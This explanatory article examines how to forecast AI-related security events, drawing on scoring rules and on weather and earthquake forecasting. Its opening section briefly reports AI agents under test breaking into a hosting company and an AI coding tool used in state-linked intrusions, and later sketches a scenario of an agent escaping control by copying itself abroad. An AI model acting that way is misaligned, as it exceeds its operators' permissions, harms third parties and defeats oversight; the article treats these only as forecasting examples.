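# Forecasting AI-related security events and the limits of methods from weather, earthquake and economic forecasting

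## What counts as an AI security event and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting AI-related security events means assigning probabilities to harmful or destabilizing developments involving artificial intelligence, in a form that others can check afterwards. Governments want these probabilities to help decide what to defend, and AI laboratories want them to help decide whether to release a new model. The practice is young and takes most of its methods from older fields, chiefly meteorology, seismology, economics and the study of war. Their forecasting records differ greatly, and much of the difference comes from what each field tries to forecast.

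The term "AI security event" covers four kinds of event. A capability shift is a jump in what AI systems can do that changes what attackers or defenders can attempt. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in intrusion attempts against about thirty organizations. Unauthorized action occurs when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, goes beyond what its operators allowed. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An international crisis counts if AI plays a substantial part in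 it. The nearest recent case dates from May 2025, when a fabricated video of a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets reached Indian news outlets while India and Pakistan were exchanging strikes, according to the investigative group Bellingcat.

Whether AI played a substantial part in that crisis is debatable, since the fighting had other causes. A forecaster has to settle such arguments beforehand. Question resolution means deciding, by criteria written in advance, whether the forecast event happened, and it fails more often than one might expect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions on current affairs in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January. From 100 questions that an expert checked by hand, they estimate that about 4% needed annulling,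 against a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. The hardest questions to resolve required showing that something had not happened. One asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the agents wrongly answered "no" because they found no search results.

AI security events are worse in this respect because victims of an intrusion may keep quiet, and proof that an AI agent was behind it can come late. OpenAI found its agents' likely role in the Hugging Face break-in a week after the attack had ended. If a set of a hundred questions contains one event and nobody detects it, the forecasts are scored as if no event had occurred.

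### Forecasts, predictions and scenarios

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability, or a range with probabilities, for an outcome that others can later check. A yes-or-no prediction omits the probability, which is a serious loss for rare events. Between March and May 1884, an American forecaster named Finley issued 2,803 predictions of "tornado" or "no tornado". According to the table reproduced in *Rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022), he correctly predicted 28 tornadoes, raised 72 false alarms, missed 23 tornadoes and correctly predicted "no tornado" 2,680 times. He was right 96.6% of the time. If he had predicted "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 98.2% of the time, but his forecasts would have been useless.

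Verbal probabilities are flawed because readers can interpret the same phrase differently. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes how Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to convert the stock phrases of intelligence reports into numbers, and found that "probable" could mean a 30% chance to one reader and 80% to another.

A scenario describes how events might unfold. For example, a laboratory loses control of an agent, the agent copies itself to servers abroad, and two governments blame each other. A scenario can help a ministry find gaps in its plans, but nobody can score it because it doesn't include a probability. Each step that makes it more vivid also makes the whole scenario less likely.

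### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A single outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster says 30% and the event happens, that is something a 30% chance allows. Scores therefore average over many questions. The most common one comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a measure that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions it is

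Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier himself summed over both answers, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every value, and some tournaments still do so. One should check the scale before comparing published figures.

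Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The penalty to expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term is zero only when p equals q, so reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a rule with this property strictly proper. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between p and y lacks this property, because someone who believed an attack had a 1% chance of happening would do best to report zero.

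Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a betting scheme in which each forecaster's reward depends on the other forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that this scheme is improper whenever more than two forecasts compete, and shows that it also misleads when two forecasts each play against a common reference. In one calculation, the reference was five times too high, one forecast gave the true probability, and a rival gave a third of the true probability. The rival won a third of the time, while the true forecast almost never won.

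The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the average of −ln(the probability given to what happened), and lower is again better. A forecast scores 0.69 if it gave 50% to what happened, 4.6 if it gave 1%, and infinity if it gave zero. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank forecasters differently, because the Brier score depends on absolute distances between probabilities and the logarithmic score on relative ones. This produces odd results for rare events. Serafini and colleagues point out that the Brier score favours a forecast of zero over any forecast more than twice the true probability, so if the true chance of a catastrophic intrusion is 1%, a forecast of 0% beats one of 3%. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argues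 that only the logarithmic score meets three basic requirements, including strict propriety. Waghmare and Ziegel take a more permissive view. They argue that the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used, because different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Where an unforeseen event would be very harmful, that reasoning favours the logarithmic score.

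### One event in a hundred questions

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within the year?", and one resolves yes. A forecaster who says 1% every time has a Brier score of (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.0099. One who says 4% every time has a score of (0.96² + 99 × 0.04²)/100 = 0.0108. The scores differ by only 0.0009, although the second forecaster overstated the danger fourfold.

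The gap's fragility is a bigger problem than its size. The 1% forecaster gains 0.0015 over the 4% forecaster on each quiet question and loses 0.0585 on the one event, which cancels the gain from 39 quiet questions. With two events in the hundred, the 1% forecaster would still be slightly ahead, but with three the order would flip. Suppose that 4% is the right probability and that the questions are independent. A hundred questions will then produce two events or fewer about 23% of the time, and the forecaster who understated the risk fourfold will score better. Real AI questions are probably not independent, because one model release can change the odds on many of them at once.

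On the logarithmic score, the same two forecasters get 0.056 and 0.073. The worse score is 30% higher than the better one, compared with 9% under the Brier score. This wider gap still rests on the same single event, and three events would reverse the ranking under either score. Serafini and colleagues worked through a larger case, in which 10,000 forecasts with a true probability of 0.1% would cover about ten events, and the rival forecast was a third of the true probability. Using confidence intervals for the difference in scores, they found that the data would support no preference between the forecasts 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score.

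Judging forecasters only on the events that occurred breaks the assumptions on which forecast evaluation rests, because it selects cases by their outcome. Lerch and his co-authors call this the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, someone who said 90% to all 100 questions would look very accurate if judged only on the one event that occurred, but their Brier score over the whole set is 0.80.

Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. In September 2022 Hickman, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a 72% chance that Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, when the crowd on the same platform said 94%. She had listed the ways he might leave the post, given each a small probability and combined them. He stayed, so her Brier score was 0.078 and the crowd's was 0.004, where lower is better. As she says, one forecast cannot settle how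 good a forecaster is, but it is easy to overestimate a risk this way in any field where one can always think of another route to disaster.

### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A Brier score mixes up different virtues. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability Pₖ. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in a group, oₖ the share of them in which the event happened, and ō the share over all N questions. Then

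Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(Pₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

base uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates cases where the event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. Base uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. In the example, it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

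| Forecaster, with one event in 100 questions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0 | infinite |
| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Always 4% | 0.0108 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 10% on ten questions (the event among them), 0% on the other ninety | 0.0090 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.033 |

The forecaster who always says 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives a defender no idea where to look. Only the forecaster in the bottom row shows where to look, by narrowing the danger to ten questions, and this improves the Brier score by just 0.0009. The difference between calibration and discrimination matters in practice because, as the verification specialists Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but cannot add discrimination. In tests by Bosse and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5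 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (an error of 0.015 against 0.018) but had a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149) because it discriminated less well.

Murphy's split suits a long run of similar questions, such as daily rain. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) examined a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, whose questions ranged from elections to disease counts. The organizers list the answers to each question in an arbitrary order, so the overall frequency of "answer A" means little, and relabelling the answers changes the calibration and discrimination figures. A question set that mixes software vulnerabilities with diplomatic crises has the same problem.

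Base uncertainty also explains why Brier scores from different question sets do not compare. A score of 0.0108 on rare events can be poor, and 0.134, the best result in the tests by Bosse and colleagues, can be good, because about 29% of their questions resolved yes and base uncertainty was therefore about 0.21. What carries over better is skill, accuracy relative to a simple benchmark. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy as a share of the total possible gain. Since a perfect Brier score is zero, this comes to

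skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / benchmark's score)

Against a benchmark of always saying 1%, the 4% forecaster has a skill of −9% and the forecaster in the bottom row has +9%.

A forecast's measured skill depends on the benchmark it is compared with. The usual benchmark is the historical frequency, or base rate, but estimating one for events that have seldom or never happened is itself a statistical problem. Siegert warns that a long-run average is often a poor choice when the data have a trend, because a weak benchmark makes the forecaster look more skilful. He gives the example of forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, scored with a relative of the Brier score for quantities. Their average error was 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.22 for the long-run record and 0.18 for a simple rule based on the previous summer. Their skill was therefore 37% relative to the long-run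 record but only 23% relative to the previous-summer rule. If AI incidents are growing more frequent, their long-run average may be a poor benchmark too.

### Four conditions for a forecasting discipline

Scores can show whether forecasts have been good. Whether a field can produce good forecasts year after year depends on what it forecasts, and four conditions help:

1. The process behind the events is stable, and forecasters understand how it works.
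2. Observers measure the process densely, both its present state and its outcomes.
3. Forecasts come due often, and forecasters soon see their scores.
4. The target does not react to the forecast.

Past frequencies and a forecaster's reputation are reliable guides to the future only if the process being forecast is stable. A process is nonstationary if its averages, spread or causal relationships change over time. Last year's frequency may then be a bad guide to next year's, and a model that fitted the old data may fail without warning. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, two forecasters can still be compared by their average scores, but the comparison applies to the period in which they made the forecasts. Knowing the mechanism offers some protection, because a person can then work out the effect of a new circumstance before any data on it exist.

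Frequent, detailed observations show forecasters the current conditions and provide the outcomes needed to score their forecasts. In AI security, laboratory tests, including simulated network attacks, yield a good deal of data on what AI systems can do, but far less is public about what attackers and agents actually do with those abilities.

How quickly forecasters get feedback depends on how often their questions resolve. Brier tested his score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, and a single place can supply a hundred of these in 25 days. A table of 85 forecasts was enough for him to suggest that the forecaster adjust his scale. A question about whether an AI-assisted attack will black out a large city before 2030 gives one outcome after several years, most likely a "no" from which the forecaster learns very little.

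A system is reflexive when publishing a forecast, or acting on it, changes the probability of the outcome. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a warning that a criminal group will use AI to attack hospitals may lead the hospitals to close the gaps in their systems, or lead the group to pick other victims. Reflexivity also distorts scoring. If a 60% warning leads defenders to prevent the attack, it gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecaster who simply said 50%.

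## How weather forecasting works and what carries over

Meteorology comes close to meeting all four conditions. The atmosphere obeys known physical laws, instruments measure it around the world, outcomes can be observed daily, and forecasts do not affect the weather. At the turn of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from current conditions and the laws of physics. Progress was slow, as Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) recount in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. Lewis Fry Richardson's early attempt had limited success. A team in Princeton ran the first computer calculations in 1950, for past weather, and real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954.

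### The forecasting cycle

A weather forecast starts with observations from satellites, aircraft and ground stations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) collects 800 million observations a day and feeds 60 million of them into its physics-based model, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Even this many observations leave gaps and contain errors, so forecasters merge them with the previous forecast for the same hour. This step is data assimilation. For a single temperature, and with independent errors, the best estimate is

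estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = F/(F + O)

F is the average squared error of the forecast and O is that of the observation. Suppose the forecast was 10°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 1 degree. Then K = F/(F + O) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4°C. The method ECMWF adopted in 1997 combines forecasts and observations in this way for the whole atmosphere. It finds the sequence of states over several hours that best fits the observations, the earlier forecast and the laws of physics.

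A gap in the observations can spoil a forecast for another continent. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. The errors probably began over the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. A rerun that kept conditions in that region close to what actually occurred roughly halved the error over Europe.

The computer then solves the equations of the atmosphere, which express the conservation of momentum, mass and energy together with the gas law. It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, works out how fast wind, pressure and temperature are changing at each point, and moves forward by a short step. In its simplest form,

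next state = present state + rate of change × length of step

By 2015, weather models calculated conditions at about half a billion grid points per time step. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now uses a grid with points 9 km apart. Models use approximate formulas for the average effect of smaller things, such as a single thundercloud.

Each run of a weather model produces one possible future. Because the starting state is uncertain, weather centres run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all within the known margin of error. They also vary the model's approximate formulas. Together, these runs are called an ensemble. If 17 of 51 runs bring heavy rain to a town, the raw probability is 17/51, or 33%.

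This count is trustworthy only if the runs differ from each other about as much as they differ from reality. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) check this in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* by comparing the spread of the runs with the error of their average. The two match well for large-scale pressure patterns but less well for temperatures near the ground. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the spread for these temperatures in 2022 was only 65–70% of the error at short range.

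Statistical correction uses past forecasts to repair such faults. A common method replaces the runs with a bell curve:

corrected temperature ~ Normal(a + b × m, c + d × s²)

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of the runs, and forecasters choose a, b, c and d to fit past outcomes. If the runs average 31°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance of passing 33°C is about 2%. If such forecasts have been half a degree too cool, with errors 1.5 times the spread, the corrected curve has a mean of 31.5°C and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, which raises the chance to 16%.

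Finally, the centres compare every forecast with what happened. They exchange scores under common standards, so each can see where others do better. ECMWF also compares its forecasts' scores with those of forecasts from ERA5, a system it keeps fixed for reconstructing past weather. Without such a reference, ECMWF could mistake a year of easily predicted weather for an improvement in its model.

### The record, and Lorenz's limit

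Bauer and colleagues estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ECMWF's newer figures show continued but uneven progress. Haiden and colleagues report that the share of its ensemble forecasts with large errors in surface temperature fell from about 7% to 3% over twenty years. In 2024, for the first time, ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature over Europe stayed above a set level of skill for more than ten days ahead. But its single-run forecasts of pressure patterns show no clear recent improvement on a measure close to the one used for the day-per-decade estimate. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to year-to-year swings that hide improvement.

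Forecasts cannot keep gaining a day of lead time per decade forever if the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was right. Small errors grow because moving air carries its properties with it. If the wind in a model is slightly wrong, the model puts warm or moist air in the wrong place, which changes the pressure there and makes the wind more wrong. Lorenz (1975) considered this process the most important cause of unpredictability and reported that small errors in large models of the time generally doubled every two to four days.

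If all errors doubled at the same rate, there would be no fixed limit, since halving the starting error would always buy another few days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors double faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones. As an illustration, suppose an error takes seven days to spread from ordinary storms to continental weather patterns, half as long to reach ordinary storms from the next scale down, and so on. The total time is

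7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 days

Measuring smaller eddies extends how far ahead the weather can be forecast, but each step down in size adds less time, and the total never exceeds 14 days. By then, two atmospheres that no instrument could tell apart would differ as much as two picked at random. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* traces what Lorenz meant by the "butterfly effect" to this argument rather than to his more famous 1963 paper.

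The two-week limit is less certain than the mechanism behind it. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the limit to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days, and so grew about sevenfold in two weeks. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model concerns its assumption about how energy is distributed among large and small eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale flow may often limit regional forecasts, in which case better large-scale observations would still help.

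A newer challenge comes from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), which reports useful skill up to 27.5 days ahead. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, to reduce its error against weather that had already happened, which forecasters can't do in advance. The gain was also much smaller when they put the adjusted starting conditions into another model, so part of it probably came from cancelling GraphCast's errors. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), restricts its findings to large-scale weather because its version of GraphCast has too coarse a grid for the smaller processes on which Lorenz's argument depends.

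Less detailed forecasts can also reach further ahead. Bauer and colleagues give a range of hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation.

### Learned weather models

GraphCast's developers built it by fitting millions of adjustable numbers to ERA5's record of past weather from 1979 onward, without using equations of motion. The model takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Repeating this step gives a forecast for any number of days, in minutes on a single graphics processor.

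ECMWF put its own learned model into operation in 2025, beside the physics-based one, and introduced a second version of the learned ensemble in May 2026. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned system's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower. It predicts the position of tropical cyclones better but makes them too weak. It still depends on the physics-based system for its starting conditions, and its grid is coarser, at 31 km. ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it aims to combine the two approaches.

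*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether learned models predict extreme weather as well as physics-based ones. Zhang and colleagues found learned models worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind, while others found them slightly better at predicting the most extreme 5% of events. Wessel and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the models were compared. Training a model to minimize squared error pushes its single forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 30°C and 40°C are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 35°C, which will always miss the heatwave. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict the record.

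They therefore compared ensembles with other ensembles, using local heat records from 2022. Records occurred 48% more often than the raw physics-based ensemble predicted, but 3% less often than Google's WeatherNext 2 predicted. On the Brier score, WeatherNext 2 had a skill of 24% relative to the physics-based ensemble, while a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble had a skill of 14%. Results for storms were more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The best one forecast storm location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds.

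Learned models can also fail when their inputs change. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model, the starting values for soil moisture changed, and the learned model began producing blobs of rain far from any real weather system. According to ECMWF (2026), the model had learned a false relationship between soil moisture and rainfall. The centre corrected the soil data and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture. Haiden and colleagues note that even without such a fault, learned models tend to lose part of their lead unless retrained on recent data.

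### The missing-hurricane experiment

Tests on recent storms cannot show how a learned model handles an event unlike any in its training data, because that data usually includes similar storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed such storms from the training data in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, a learned model from Nvidia, on weather from 1979 to 2015. The first used the full record, and the second left out randomly chosen data. The third left out every sample that contained a Category 3 to 5 hurricane anywhere in the world. The fourth left out only the samples with such storms in the North Atlantic, and the fifth left out only those with such storms in the western Pacific.

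The team then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on the full record and on the record with random gaps correctly predicted that the storms would intensify, but the version trained without strong hurricanes did not. One of the researchers said in the University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* that this model "always underestimated the event". For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every run in its ensemble predicted a weakening storm. Their central pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals, typical of Category 2 in these data, while the pressure in ERA5 reached 960 (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

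A forecast based on counting those runs would have given what happened a probability of zero, and so received an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. An ensemble captures only the uncertainties that its makers vary. These runs all had the same gap in their training, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

The two versions trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better. They still predicted strong storms there, though less accurately than the version trained on the full record, so FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from hurricanes elsewhere. It could not learn to predict strong hurricanes from the deep low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes, even though these remained in every training set and had equally extreme pressures and winds. Sun and colleagues explain this by the relationship between wind and pressure, which is tight in the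 tropics and looser farther north, so storms of similar strength did not help unless they shared the hurricane's mechanism.

These results come from one model and one kind of event, although Sun and colleagues expect them to apply more widely. Other studies provide some evidence against a general failure. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the longest and most intense rainstorms from a generative model, but the model still produced many storms in the excluded range. Producing plausible storms is easier than forecasting a particular one, but the result suggests that some learned models can go beyond their records. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a learned model and obtained a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a much lower pressure. The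 heat records in the study by Wessel and colleagues are weaker evidence, because a record temperature for one place and month may be ordinary in a neighbouring region or another month.

To forecast a kind of event that isn't in the record, a forecaster needs either a precedent with the same mechanism or knowledge of the mechanism itself. Physics-based weather models contain that knowledge. In 2012, forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's westward turn into the US coast eight days ahead, though it had no close precedent. AI security forecasters have to rely mostly on precedents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, but it wasn't an attack, so it is little help in predicting how an AI agent would spread through networks. The NotPetya worm of 2017 is a closer match because it spread by itself from one network to the next, though it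 involved no AI.

### What carries over to AI security

Weather forecasters' methods of verification carry over almost unchanged. A laboratory can write down its probabilities, fix the criteria for resolving them, score all of them and publish the results beside a simple benchmark. It can also avoid ranking one forecaster's single most likely date against another's full range of dates, the same kind of mistake that Wessel and colleagues found in comparisons of weather models.

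Analysts can also use ensembles to forecast AI-related security events, but the resulting probabilities are harder to check. An analyst can build a model of AI-assisted intrusions, vary the number of attackers, their success rate and the speed at which defenders repair software, and run it 10,000 times. If 300 runs contain a major breach, the model gives a probability of 3%. A weather centre sets the ranges for its inputs from measured errors and can compare the spread of its runs with new outcomes every day. The analyst's ranges are mostly judgement, and major breaches are too rare to show whether the spread was right, so the 3% reflects the analyst's assumptions until it can be tested against outcomes.

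Security forecasting has no known equations equivalent to the laws of motion in meteorology. Attackers choose their targets, and a new AI model can suddenly change what they are able to attempt. The soil-moisture failure is a mild version of this problem. ECMWF could repair it because it knew which input had changed and could see immediately that the rain was false. An analyst whose model of attackers has become wrong may see no such evidence of the error for years.

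AI security also has fewer measurements than weather forecasting, and questions about major attacks resolve too rarely to provide the outcomes that statistical correction needs. With only two or three events, an analyst could choose values of a, b, c and d that fit those events perfectly but don't help predict new ones.

Meteorologists also benefit from forecasting the hazard separately from the harm. An evacuation may save thousands of people but doesn't change the hurricane's track, so forecasters can still score their track forecast. AI security forecasters can partly copy this by forecasting attempted intrusions as well as successful ones. The separation will be less clean because attackers can read the warning and change their plans.

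The best case for optimism is that weather forecasting was once poor too. According to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, forecasts more than a day ahead were of doubtful use fifty years before the article, and a one-week forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980. Anyone judging the field by Richardson's attempt would have badly underestimated it. Much of the later improvement came from better measurement. The southern hemisphere has few ground stations, but its forecasts became as good as the northern hemisphere's once centres learned to make full use of satellite data. Measurement in AI security is still at an early stage, and the field's present record may be just as poor a guide to what it can achieve.

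One weakness of the analogy is that meteorologists had the right equations decades before they had the computers and observations to use them. The analogy is most convincing for frequent, small events. A laboratory that monitors thousands of agent tasks a day could forecast how many will involve an attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, and score the forecast the next morning. Within months it would have a record long enough for calibration and statistical correction. But that record would cover minor violations, and might not help the laboratory forecast serious ones. FourCastNet forecast ordinary weather accurately, but not Category 5 hurricanes when its training data lacked strong storms.

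## How earthquake forecasting works and what carries over

Most seismologists estimate how many earthquakes of a given size a region will have over a given period. They have given up trying to predict the day of an earthquake because, unlike weather forecasters, they cannot observe the present state of the system. An earthquake begins when part of a fault, often about ten kilometres down, slips under stress that has built up over decades or centuries. No instrument can measure that stress along a whole fault, and a slip that will stop at magnitude 3 looks much like the start of one that will grow to magnitude 7.

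Seismologists use the word "prediction" for a claim that names the time, place and size of one earthquake. Zhang, Wen and colleagues report in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) that most claimed predictions have failed or proved incomplete. A few groups still try to make them, including a Russian-led programme that has tested its method in real time since 1992.

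### The laws of size and aftershocks

Large earthquakes are rarer than small ones in a regular proportion, which Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter expressed as

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. In most regions b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

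Suppose b = 1 and a region has one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every ten years. Then N = 0.1 at M = 6, which makes a equal to 5. At M = 7 the formula gives log₁₀ N = −2, or 0.01 earthquakes a year, which is one per century on average. If these earthquakes occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − exp(−0.01 × 30) = 1 − exp(−0.3) ≈ 26%

A seismologist can make this estimate even if the region has no magnitude 7 on record, which makes the law useful for studying disasters that haven't happened yet. The estimate is reliable only if large earthquakes follow the same rule as small ones. The law also describes a heavy tail, a distribution of sizes in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is only ten times rarer, so a few great earthquakes release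 most of the energy.

Aftershocks follow a second regularity, the Omori-Utsu law:

n(t) = K / (t + c)ᵖ

Here n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day, t is the number of days since the main earthquake, and K sets the overall number. The constant c is a short delay, usually a fraction of a day, and p, usually close to 1, sets how fast the sequence fades. With K = 100, c = 0.1 and p = 1, the formula gives about 91 aftershocks per day after one day, about 10 after ten days, and about 1 after a hundred days.

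The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, combines the two laws. It treats every earthquake as a possible cause of others, so aftershocks can have their own aftershocks. In the form used by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, and with the Omori-Utsu law written out, the expected number of earthquakes per day at time t is

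λ(t) = μ + Σ k exp[α(mⱼ − M₀)] / (t − tⱼ + c)ᵖ

The background rate μ covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. The sum runs over all past earthquakes, each with its time tⱼ and magnitude mⱼ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, k sets how many aftershocks an earthquake of magnitude M₀ produces, and α sets how steeply that number rises with magnitude. The constants c and p have the same roles as before. Fuller versions of the model also include distance from past earthquakes. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for their forecasts (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024, *EarthquakeNPP*).

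In the region of the earlier example, an ordinary week has about two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more and a 0.2% chance of one of magnitude 6 or more. Suppose that after a burst of activity, ETAS gives an expected 20 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for the coming week. With b = 1, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching magnitude 6, so the chance of at least one that large rises to about 2%. Seismologists call this tenfold increase a probability gain. There is still about a 98% chance that no earthquake that large happens that week.

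*Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) points out that ETAS does not track the changing state of a fault. In ETAS an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones, although a real earthquake may also relieve stress. Stockman and colleagues say seismologists commonly accept that the model is wrong in ways like these, but use it because it forecasts well.

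### Parkfield and L'Aquila

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985, scientists from the US Geological Survey and the University of California, Berkeley, put the chance of another by 1993 at 90–95%, and researchers filled the area with instruments to record it. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, eleven years after the forecast's deadline, though the forecast was right about its place and size. The instruments showed no clear warning beforehand.

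Their high figure came partly from treating the 1934 earthquake, which followed a gap of only twelve years, as an early exception to the pattern. A bell curve fitted to all five gaps would have given about 60%, given that no earthquake had happened by 1985. A constant rate of one earthquake per 22 years would have given about 30%. Five gaps were too few to show which of these models was right.

At L'Aquila in central Italy, officials were too reassuring. Small earthquakes had shaken the city for months, and a local technician was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March 2009, the day after a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the government's commission on major risks met in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. In the ETAS model, by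 contrast, each small earthquake slightly raises the chance of a large one. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 308 people.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them. Many reports abroad instead described the defendants as scientists punished for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

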